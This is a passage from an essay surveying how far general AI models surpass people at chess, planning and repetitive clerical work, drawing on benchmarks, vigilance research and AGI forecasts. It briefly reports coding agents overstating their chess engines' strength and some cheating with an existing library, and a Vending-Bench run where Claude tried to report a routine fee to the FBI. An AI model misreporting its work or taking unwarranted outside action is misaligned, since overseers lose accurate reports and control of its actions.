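A solver's speed and exactness don't help until somebody has turned all this into facts, actions and goals. Even in *SokoBench*, where the model wrote the formal problem, people had written and verified the list of actions beforehand. A mistake in this translation can make a valid plan useless.

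Good measurements of open-ended planning are scarce. Some early studies asked language models to plan household tasks, such as moving things around a kitchen, but Valmeekam and colleagues point out that human judges tend to accept a plan that sounds plausible even when nobody could carry it out. One test in their own benchmark is slightly more realistic. Partway through a plan, the block in the robot's hand unexpectedly ends up on another block, and the model has to make a new plan. GPT-3 succeeded in 47 of 600 cases and InstructGPT in 40. But the test still listed the possible actions and included only one kind of surprise.

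There is no good human score for long-range planning. Chollet thinks human intelligence isn't adapted to planning more than a few years ahead, which sounds right but isn't a measurement. A ten-year career plan takes ten years to test, and nobody can go back and try a different plan for comparison.

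## Chess programs and general models that play chess

A game of chess gives a clear result within hours, unlike a career plan. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought some programs might beat anyone at chess, but "they will not be exclusively chess programs". He expected them to be generally intelligent and as moody as people, so one might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

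In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis considered this prediction thoroughly disproved, even though IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whom it would beat in 1997. His reason was that Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone. Yet it could not learn, and it could not answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

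Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about a deeper point. He credited Kasparov's win to the ability to step back from the game, see where Deep Blue was weak and exploit it. This is an advantage of general reasoning, but it wasn't enough to win the rematch a year later. A program didn't need general reasoning to look ahead better than any person.

### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that only plays chess. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, describe its main parts. The engine stores the exact position, generates the possible moves and discards any that would leave its own king in check. It then tries each remaining move on its internal board, followed by each possible reply, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line of play. The simplest scores only add up the value of the pieces,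 while better ones also include factors such as the safety of the king.

The engine works backward from these scores, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black's best reply leaves White a pawn ahead. The engine then examines the second and finds a reply that wins a knight for Black. It can reject the second move without checking Black's other replies, because this one already makes the move worse for White than the first.

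This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. If every position has 30 legal moves, looking six moves ahead (three by each player) leads to 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions. Pruning cuts this to about 54,000 if the engine tries the best moves first.

An engine can also misjudge a position if it stops calculating in the middle of an exchange. If the last move in a line is a queen taking a pawn, the score will include an extra pawn even when the opponent could take the queen next. So engines usually keep following captures until the position is quiet.

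People wrote Deep Blue's scoring rules by hand. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search focused on the promising moves. The search usually improved on the network's estimates, so training adjusted the network to produce the improved estimates without searching, which in turn made the next search better. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, recount how AlphaZero overtook the best engines that used handwritten scoring. Stockfish, now the strongest engine, later switched to a neural network as well.

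Elo ratings put players on a common scale. They predict the share of points a player will win, counting a draw as half a point:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) ÷ 400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the game points. Websites and federations use different scales, so the same person can have several ratings.

Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster at 2730 on the rating scale of Lichess, a free chess website. They rate Stockfish at 1978 when it is limited to 10 positions per move, 2597 with 1,000 and 2838 with 3,000. Stockfish normally searches millions of positions per second, so it needs only a few milliseconds per move to play better than a typical grandmaster.

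### Language models at the board

General language models were at first very bad at chess. *Can a Large Language Model play chess?* describes an experiment in which several of them, including GPT-4o mini, won no games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves.

Writing out their working helped models a great deal. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on dozens of newer models. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, compared with 0.7% for the others, which lost most of their games by failing to give a valid move or command. Against a proper chess engine, OpenAI's o3 at its low-effort setting reached a rating of only 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the site's average player.

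In August 2025, Google and its data science platform Kaggle held a knockout chess tournament for eight general models. OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. The models received only text and, according to Chessdom, had no tools or program to check their moves. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, estimated Grok's rating at about 800 and o3's at about 1200, according to The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI*.

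Illegal moves were a serious problem for many models at the time. Liu, He and colleagues tested 13 models in *ChessArena*. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 made an illegal move 0.3% of the time when given a list of legal moves and 8.7% of the time without one. None of the 13 models beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human amateurs.

The best models have since passed that level. The chessbenchllm leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, includes models released as late as November 2026. Each model gets the position, a diagram of the board and the earlier moves, and most can reason in writing. The published rules mention no tools. A model that gives an illegal move gets one more try, and forfeits the game if that move is also illegal.

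| Model | Rating | 95% range | Games | Moves legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 1430 | 1277–1582 | 39 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 501 | 359–643 | 55 | 96.8% |
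| GPT-5.1 (no written working) | 487 | 373–600 | 59 | 96.1% |

An average club player might have an official tournament rating of about 1500, or roughly 1770 on this scale. The top three models in the table are probably better than that, though two of them have played very few games. They still make mistakes that a club player rarely would. Claude Fable 5.2 makes legal moves 98.2% of the time, so it has about an even chance of trying at least one illegal move in a 40-move game.

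Chess strength doesn't follow general ability very closely. GPT-5.5 can multiply four-digit numbers without written working, but on the chess leaderboard it did far worse than the older GPT-5.1 and hardly better than an opponent that moves at random (rated 400).

The test conditions also make a big difference. Bhaskar and colleagues had models play 32 games each against engines, with written working and no mention of tools, and rated GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, which is 484 points above its leaderboard rating. Between two players, a gap that size implies that the stronger one would win 94% of the points. One possible reason for the gap is that the model reasoned for longer in their test, where a game often cost more than $15, although both tests used the high-effort setting.

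Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating of the general models in that test, at 2201. At that rating, it would win about 4.5% of the points against the median grandmaster. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the chess engine Stockfish a rating of 3652 in April 2026, and Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts it nearly 800 points above Carlsen's peak rating. The comparison with Carlsen is rough, because engines get their ratings mostly by playing one another.

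### Losing track of the board

A model can explain why White should control the center and then try to move a piece that isn't there. Advice about the center is good in most positions, and books and websites repeat it constantly, but whether a move is legal depends on exactly where the pieces are.

An engine updates its stored board after every move, while a model has to work out the position from text. If a bishop goes to b5 and later retreats to a4, both moves stay in the record, and a model that relies on the earlier one will put the bishop on the wrong square. *ChessQA* (2025) mentions tests in which models fail to rebuild the board from long lists of moves.

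Giving the model the current position removes much, but not all, of this work. In the usual notation, "2n5" describes a row with two empty squares, a black knight and five more empty squares, so the model has to count correctly to find the knight. It also has to work out the new position after every move it looks ahead, and that position isn't in the text unless the model writes it out.

Bhaskar and colleagues measured how much harder this makes looking ahead. They gave models 1,000 positions from human games and asked for a move and the moves they expected to follow. They counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. GPT-5.6 Sol's first move avoided a mistake in 86.8% of positions, but its whole expected line was free of mistakes in only 61.5%.

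Some models also accept impossible positions. *Beyond Accuracy*, a chess study unrelated to the multiplication paper of the same name, gave models a position with a white pawn on White's own back row, where a white pawn can never be. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected it, but four other models gave it a score, and one of them rated a win for White as certain. Stockfish scored the position too, so this weakness isn't limited to language models.

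### Teaching a model chess, or letting it write an engine

Training on chess can produce very strong play without search. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a Llama model, Meta's language-model design, on chess and estimated its rating at 2630. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that a DeepMind network of the same general type reached 2895 on Lichess by choosing a move directly from the board. But that network outputs only chess moves, so it's closer to an engine than to a general reasoner.

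Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model with little chess training to a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero, so that the model could use the network's internal signals. They first trained the connections with questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. Then they repeatedly had the combined model analyze the positions after its candidate moves and trained it on the improved explanations. After seven rounds, its rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's.

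After the first stage of training on explanations, the full model avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles. A version with the same chess network but without the lessons about the board did so in only 1.3%, and its estimated rating was 514. Without those lessons, the language model could make almost no use of the grandmaster-level chess network it contained. The hardware argument depends on the unstated premise that a reasoning system can use the computing ability built into it, and that premise failed here.

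A separate version of the language model, trained without the chess network and given a written description of the board instead, was rated 514. The headline of Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) makes this sound like the finished model with the network removed. Novaknown gives the chess network's own rating as 2987, so the combined model plays worse than the part that supplies its chess knowledge. The combined model explains its moves, but GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, rated its use of chess concepts well below that of Sol's own explanations.

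A model that can program has an easier way to play chess well, which is to write a chess engine. Acher and Jézéquel asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to write complete engines without giving them any chess advice. The agents produced 34 engines in 17 programming languages, including COBOL and the typesetting language LaTeX. The best had ratings between 1900 and 2100. The agents tended to overestimate their engines' strength, often by hundreds of points, and a few cheated by using an existing chess library.

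The results can be much stronger with a person's help. *Sable 1.6*, a 2026 forum post by Dylan Hogarth, describes a chess engine that Claude coded under his direction in about a week. Hogarth, who designed the approach and ran the training and tests, estimates the engine's rating at about 3200. If that's even roughly right, Claude can help write a program that would easily beat both Claude and any grandmaster. The rating measures the engine's play rather than Claude's, because the engine does the looking ahead.

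### Why one game is weak evidence

People have built chess programs that plan at a superhuman level but can't reason generally, and general reasoning models that don't play chess at a superhuman level, so neither ability automatically brings the other. These examples are much weaker evidence of how well a general model would plan something other than chess.

Chess suits computers unusually well. It has a short list of possible actions with exactly known effects, like the block problems that formal planners solve, and a program can try out millions of plans without risk. Both players can also see the whole board. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, points out that real decisions rarely involve such complete information, which is why Kaggle has added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, to its tests.

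Even in chess, the best plan against a person may differ from the best plan against a perfect opponent. Jacobs describes young grandmasters who choose slightly worse moves because their opponents will find them unfamiliar and hard to answer. An engine that assumes perfect replies doesn't consider how hard a move is for a person to answer. People may be able to exploit models in a similar way, and chessbenchllm predicts that models would do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better than engines at finding systematic weaknesses.

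A poor chess rating may also reflect a lack of chess training. The Independent reports that Elon Musk, commenting on Grok 4's performance in the 2025 tournament, said xAI had spent "almost no effort on chess". A small model improved greatly after researchers trained it on chess, which suggests that more effort can make a big difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro would lose nearly every game to a grandmaster, but it solved more formal planning problems than a competition-winning solver.

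## Doing the same task many times

A clerk may type nearly the same form thousands of times. Fitts's list assigned this kind of routine work to machines, and people who expect AGI to be superhuman at it usually argue that machines don't get tired. The strength of this argument depends on how many human mistakes come from tiredness.

### How often people slip

During the Second World War, British radar operators kept missing German submarines, and in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he reproduced the operators' working conditions in a laboratory. Volunteers watched a pointer that jumped the same distance around a blank white dial every second, and they had to report the occasional double jump. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 double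 jumps in 20 minutes, or one movement in a hundred.

Anyone can spot a double jump for a minute or two, but *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it completely, and so did a telephone call, at least for a while. The caller told the volunteers to try harder, but the interruption probably helped more than the advice, because warning another group to be especially alert had no effect.

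Psychologists still disagree about what goes wrong. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of experiments. Many found that people could still tell a signal from a non-signal as well as before but had become more reluctant to report one, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. Other experiments found that people became worse at telling the two apart, and some people may have stopped looking.

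Typing data from paper forms is closer to the work a language model might take over. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from studies published between 1978 and 2008. The table shows its averages beside some figures from HEART, a method safety engineers use to estimate how often people will make mistakes in places such as nuclear plants.

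| Task | Errors per 10,000 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Highly practiced routine task | 4 | HEART estimate |
| Typing data, two people compared | 14 | Measured |
| Typing data, one person | 29 | Measured |
| Moving a load by a set procedure, with some checking | 30 | HEART estimate |
| Scanning forms by machine | 74 | Measured |
| Extracting data from medical records | 657 | Measured |
| Complex task that needs understanding and skill | 1,600 | HEART estimate |

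At 29 errors per 10,000, a typist who enters one number from each of 5,000 invoices will get 14 or 15 wrong on average. The chance of entering all 5,000 correctly is about one in two million. The scanners in these studies made more mistakes than the typists, even though boredom doesn't affect a scanner.

When two people typed everything, 1,400 entries in a million were still wrong. If their errors were independent, both would get the same entry wrong only about 8 times in a million. The two figures come from different sets of studies, which didn't all count errors in the same way, but the gap is so large that many of the remaining errors probably had a common cause, such as bad handwriting that misled both typists.

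Error rates also vary widely between workplaces. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes four sites that each entered more than a million values. The best site made about one error in 6,800 values, and the worst made one in 47. In *Quality control of phenotypic forms data*, a large diabetes study required its data-entry staff to pass a test first. Their error rate was 0.1%, a third of the typical rate for one person.

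HEART gives some idea of how much tiredness contributes. The analyst starts with a basic error rate and increases it by a multiplier for each condition that makes the job harder. In a crane example from the Energy Institute's *Human reliability analysis* (2011), the basic rate is 3 errors in 1,000 lifts. The analysts judged that time pressure at the site made errors six times as likely, raising the rate to 18 in 1,000.

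Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked these multipliers against later research. Being unfamiliar with a task can make errors about 17 times as likely, time pressure 11 times and distraction up to 4 times. Working at three in the morning rather than four in the afternoon multiplies the error rate by 2.4, while boredom multiplies it by only 1.4 and a lost night's sleep by 1.2. If boredom had its full effect on the average typist, removing it would cut errors from 29 per 10,000 to about 21. A machine that never tires has a real advantage, but a smaller one than the usual argument suggests.

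### The same question, different answers

A conventional program normally gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, even when that output is wrong. If a payroll program has a bug that rounds pay down, every payslip will be affected, and a programmer who finds the bug can fix them all at once.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Rewording the question or reordering the information in it can also change the answer. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists many studies that found such effects, even between questions that mean exactly the same thing. The text already in the conversation can also affect the answer, which is a particular problem for repetitive work because every finished item adds more text.

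Developers can turn down most of the randomness, but this doesn't always make the answers identical. *GardenBench* (2026) mentions an experiment by Cui and Alexander in which models gave different answers to the same prompt at the same settings. Rounding is one possible cause. A computer that stores decimals in the usual way gets 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). If a busy server adds up the same numbers in a different order, two tokens that were almost equally likely may swap ranks, and all the text after them can change.

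People aren't perfectly consistent either. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 70 people retried everyday reasoning questions they had got wrong, and their first and second answers agreed only moderately. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) compares people and models on English-language standardized tests and finds that they vary in different ways. People's mistakes depend on what they have studied, how tired they are and which strategies they prefer, while models can switch between right and wrong answers when the order of the options changes.

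### Once, or every time

Researchers measure consistency by giving a model the same task several times. They then calculate either how often it succeeds at least once in *k* tries, usually written pass@*k*, or how often it succeeds in all *k*, written pass^*k*. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, then

at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

success every time = *p*ᵏ

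A model that is right 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries, since the chance of eight failures is one in 100 million. But it will succeed all eight times only 43% of the time.

Whether one success is enough or every attempt must succeed depends on the job. Someone looking for a proof can make many attempts and keep one that a proof checker accepts, but a company sending out eight invoices needs all eight to be right.

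Real tries usually aren't independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. It scores 90% on both measures, however many tries it gets. *GardenBench* cites a result by Mehta in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If the tries had been independent, the rate would have fallen to 1.7%, so the agent must have been quite reliable on some tasks and very poor at others.

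Still, strong models often fail at tasks they have shown they can do. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on 17 engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries but only a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran a Claude Sonnet model five times on each of 87 tasks. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them all five times. A benchmark that ran each task once could have recorded either a pass or a failure on any of the other 12.

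Better models are more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared how well two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, found the causes of software failures. Given three tries at each case, Sol found the cause at least once in only 2 to 7 percentage points more of the cases than Luna did. But the share of cases that a model solved on some tries and not on others was about a third for Luna and 7 or 8% for Sol. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models repeated their successes more often on every benchmark it examined except one about health.

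These tests are far too small to compare a model with a typist. A model would have to get about 1,030 items right in a row before we could be 95% confident that it makes fewer than 29 errors per 10,000. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data-science question about 100 times, which can reveal a lot of instability that a single run would miss, but even 100 perfect answers are compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%.

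### Humanity's First Exam

Most benchmarks for new models are difficult, so they are a poor measure of how often a model makes mistakes on easy tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a neon sign, and the model has to name the color of the third letter of each word. Another shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

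The questions come in families of four, each made up of an original question and three close variants. At least one of five strong models got the original wrong at least once in four tries. The original also had to pass a test of "shock value", meaning that the mistake would look absurd coming from such a capable system.

The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family of questions, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Some of the smaller models did much worse, and the lowest score was under 20%. The top five were inconsistent rather than incapable, since they could solve every family at least some of the time.

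Independent errors would be enough to explain a fall of this size, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 88.5% of the time. Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that models had failed, so the scores don't mean that the best models get 3% of all easy questions wrong. They are better evidence that such questions still exist than of how common they are.

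Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped a good deal with text and symbols but much less with pictures, presumably because thinking longer doesn't help a model that has already misread the picture. In office work, a model can therefore avoid most of the problem if it receives invoices as text instead of having to read photographs of crumpled receipts.

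### Running a vending machine for months

A model can answer an easy question in seconds, but a repetitive job can last for months. In 2025 the company Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find products, email suppliers, set prices and keep the machine stocked. No single day's work is difficult, and most days are similar, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens.

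Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the models in the original test, finishing with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory over five runs. A person who tried it once finished with $844. But in its worst run, Claude sold nothing.

Every model had some runs that went badly wrong. These typically began with a small mistake, such as assuming that an order had arrived because its delivery date had come. The model would send someone to stock the vending machine, find there was nothing to stock and conclude that something was seriously wrong. In one run, Claude treated the business as closed and, when the daily fee was still charged to its account, tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Models rarely recovered from such episodes, whereas a person might have tried again later.

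The breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's memory for the conversation filled up. A small misunderstanding stayed in the record, and the model's later messages built on it. Similarly, errors in the record led to more errors in the running-total experiment described earlier.

Andon Labs followed this with Vending-Bench 2, which covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Newer models stay on track much better. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 three months later. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, so these models had mostly learned to avoid serious failures but not to run the business well. Their shortfall has more to do with planning and bargaining than with staying on track over the year.

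### Is this a kind of fatigue?

Models tend to get less accurate as their input grows, even when the task stays equally simple. For its 2025 report *Context Rot*, the database company Chroma had 18 models copy text that repeated a single word up to thousands of times, with one slightly different word somewhere in it. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, whereas a conventional program would copy text of any length perfectly.

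Old information can also interfere with new. Suppose a stock list updates the price of milk ten times. A model asked for the current price may give an earlier one. People make this mistake too, but Song and colleagues cite Wang and Sun, who found the effect to be much larger in models.

Like Mackworth's volunteers, a model performs well at first, gets worse as the work goes on, and recovers after a fresh start. But the model's accuracy depends on what is in its input, not on how long it has been working. It handles the thousandth invoice as well as the first if the thousandth arrives in a new conversation. It also makes no difference whether the software sends the model an invoice every second or one a week, whereas a volunteer who watched the clock for only two minutes a day would presumably never have got worse.

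The closest human parallel may be the reluctance to report signals. People who have watched 99 ordinary jumps may come to expect another. Similarly, after a model has written "no error found" 99 times, the pattern strongly favors the same phrase again, because text that repeats itself usually keeps doing so. The model might therefore miss an error in the hundredth invoice. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

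People can also get used to a task by practicing it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practiced a detection task several hundred times until it became automatic. After that, their performance no longer declined during a session. A language model can't get used to a task this way unless its developers train it further, because its weights don't change while it works.

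### Starting afresh for every item

Because the accumulated text causes the trouble, the simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for each item, containing only the instructions and that item, as in the million-move Tower of Hanoi run. This is much like restarting an emulation from a rested copy.

It's also cheap. Suppose the instructions and an invoice come to 800 tokens and the answer to 50, and the developer charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. Then

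800 × $0.000002 + 50 × $0.00001 = $0.0021

or about a fifth of a cent per invoice, which makes $10.50 for 5,000. A clerk who needs 30 seconds per invoice and earns $25 an hour costs about 21 cents per invoice, or $1,042 in all. The company could run every invoice through the model three times, take the majority answer and still spend only 3% of what the clerk costs.

Starting fresh on each item also has a drawback, because some mistakes show up only when items are compared. A clerk may notice that a supplier has sent the same invoice twice, but a model that sees one invoice at a time can't. Ordinary software can catch exact duplicates, but it's less likely to catch an invoice sent again with a new number and slightly different wording.

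The savings are smaller when each item takes longer and people have to supervise. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), a model gave 247 programming students oral exams on their own code, in 546 sittings. The model cost at most $1.37 per sitting on average. Human examiners would have spent about 16 minutes on each sitting, or 146 hours in total, which comes to $6.70 per sitting at $25 an hour. But a teaching assistant also spent about 40 hours running the system, which adds $1.83 per sitting at the same wage, more than the model cost. With ten times as many students, the cost per sitting would probably fall a lot, because much of the supervision doesn't grow with the number of students.

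### Letting a program do the repetition

The other remedy is for the model to write a program that does the repetitive work. This works when somebody can state the rule in advance and the items come in a predictable form, as in converting dates, renaming files, adding up invoices and finding exact duplicates. The program takes almost no computation per item and treats the five-thousandth item exactly as it treats the first.

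The risk is that the program will repeat one mistake thousands of times. If it reads 03/04/2026 as the third of April, it will misdate invoices from any supplier who writes the month first. But mistakes like this are easier to find than scattered slips, because checking a few invoices from each supplier should expose them.

A program doesn't help much when every item needs judgment. No short rule can decide whether a customer's complaint is sarcastic, whether a student understands her own code or which symptoms in a doctor's notes matter for a study. The model can write a program that sends 5,000 complaints to a language model one by one, but a language model is still doing the repetitive work, and doing it inconsistently.

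Many jobs mix routine cases with unusual ones. Suppose 4,500 of the 5,000 invoices follow a few standard layouts and the rest are handwritten or otherwise odd. A model that gets 99.5% of invoices right would make about 25 mistakes if it read them all. If a correct program handled the standard ones, and the model were equally accurate on the other 500, the model would make two or three. In practice the odd ones will be harder, so the gain will be somewhat smaller.

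The repetitive tasks that are hard to write a program for are also the ones people do worst. Extracting data from medical records, which involves deciding what the notes mean, produced over 20 times as many errors as typing. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes research by Messer and others in which 28 people graded programming work with the same marking guide. They barely agreed with one another, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. A model could do better than these graders without being very reliable.

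On such tasks, a model may make fewer errors than people do, but its errors may be more alike. Students in the oral exams filed 23 appeals, 13 of which came from a single recurring error. Appeals are an incomplete measure, since few students complain about a grade that is too high. A team of human examiners would probably have made a wider variety of mistakes, each affecting fewer students. The recurring error did more damage before anyone noticed it, but the staff could then correct it for every affected student.

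## Forecasts that rely on the claim

A forecast of when machines will reach the human level is often also a forecast of when they will pass it. Suppose somebody gives even odds of human-level AI by 2040. If general reasoning on a computer brings superhuman calculation, planning and clerical work with it, that person should also give about even odds of a machine that beats everyone at those tasks by then. If those abilities don't come with general reasoning, each needs its own forecast. A government that expected stronger machines to arrive ten years after human-level ones could plan to watch the human-level ones at work first.

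### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents assumed that such machines would exist at some point and estimated the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point, and within thirty. "Vastly better" could mean vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had asked about the same progression in 2016.

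| Survey | Respondents | Median chance within two years | Median chance within thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 10% | 60% |

Most AI researchers don't seem to think that human-level reasoning on fast hardware would make a machine vastly superhuman at everything. If they did, the two-year figure would have been close to 100%.

But the answers provide very little evidence about calculation or repetitive work. The question is about *all* professions, so the answer depends on the one where machines have the smallest lead. A respondent could be certain that machines would be far better than people at arithmetic and bookkeeping from the first day, and still write 10% because they thought machines would probably be only slightly better at nursing.

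The words "vastly cheaper" make the low figure a bit odd. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. After two years, the same work would cost at most a sixteenth as much, even if the machine were no smarter. Perhaps respondents didn't consider a factor of sixteen vast, or were thinking of physical jobs, since cheaper chips do little to lower the price of robot hardware.

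Respondents thought a dramatic speed-up in technological progress was more likely than machines vastly better than people. In both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of such a speed-up, for example tenfold, was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Many apparently thought machines could transform research without being vastly better than people at every job.

All these numbers depend heavily on wording, as the 2023 survey shows. AI Impacts reports that it had 2,778 respondents, and that 1,714 of their answers went into a combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence. That forecast gave an even chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast. The surveys also ask about "full automation of labor", which the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire defines as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that can do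 every task can presumably do every occupation, so the two dates ought to be close, but the 2023 survey's even-chance date for full automation was 2116, 69 years later. It would therefore be unwise to read much into the difference between a 10% answer and a 30% one.

### The order of arrival

Genewein and colleagues are more definite than the survey respondents. They expect the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks" because of what current models can do, so their claim is an observation about the order in which abilities arrive. They don't deduce it from generality or digital hardware, and it would hold equally if the abilities had come entirely from training and tools.

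The observation and the hardware argument lead to the same forecast for many tasks, but to different forecasts for some important ones. The hardware argument implies that a machine that reasons as well as a person should be superhuman at all exact and repetitive work. On DeepMind's reasoning, it should be superhuman only at what models already do better than people, or soon will. Entering 5,000 invoices without a mistake is a good test case, since nobody has shown that a language model working alone does this better than a careful typist.

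The observation also assumes that new models keep the abilities of old ones. They usually do, though GPT-5.5's chess rating is far below that of the older GPT-5.1.

### Turning speed and copies into progress

Scenario forecasts rely on different advantages, such as speed and the number of copies that can be run. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to do AI research. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its latest model, which *AI 2027* treats as equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times as fast as a person. That amounts to 1.5 million excellent programmers, but they make the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as before. By September, 300,000 copies of a better model are thinking at about 50 times human speed, so each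 does a year of human thinking in about a week.

Adding programmers speeds up research much less than proportionally, because they have to wait for experiments, and experiments need chips. By Amdahl's law, if a fifth of research time is spent waiting for results, even infinitely fast researchers would finish only five times as fast. The number of good ideas to try at once is also limited, so later programmers add less than earlier ones.

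The supply of copies depends on computing power and on how efficiently models use it. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends:

1.5 (better hardware) × 2.5 (more spending) × 3 (better algorithms) = 11.25

The forecasters round down to tenfold annual growth in the number of copies a company can run. At that rate, each copy today would become ten billion in a decade. They point out that the real number could be far lower, because better models might need more computing power per copy and companies might use much of their computing power for research instead.

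Copies then affect progress through a loop, which *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how large an increase each stage produces in the next. The second stage is the most doubtful, because labor can grow quickly while the number of chips for experiments stays the same.

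There is now some evidence about this loop. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Davidson thinks this rules out the view that a shortage of chips stops extra labor from helping at all, but says the shortage could still matter later. The estimate is hard for outsiders to judge because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

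The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts a great deal in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

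Lifland and colleagues expect machines to go from automating one profession to beating experts at nearly everything within a short time. They base this on a loop in which automated researchers build better systems. The hardware argument also implies a short gap, but if the loop turned out to be weak, digital hardware alone wouldn't bring the two dates close together.

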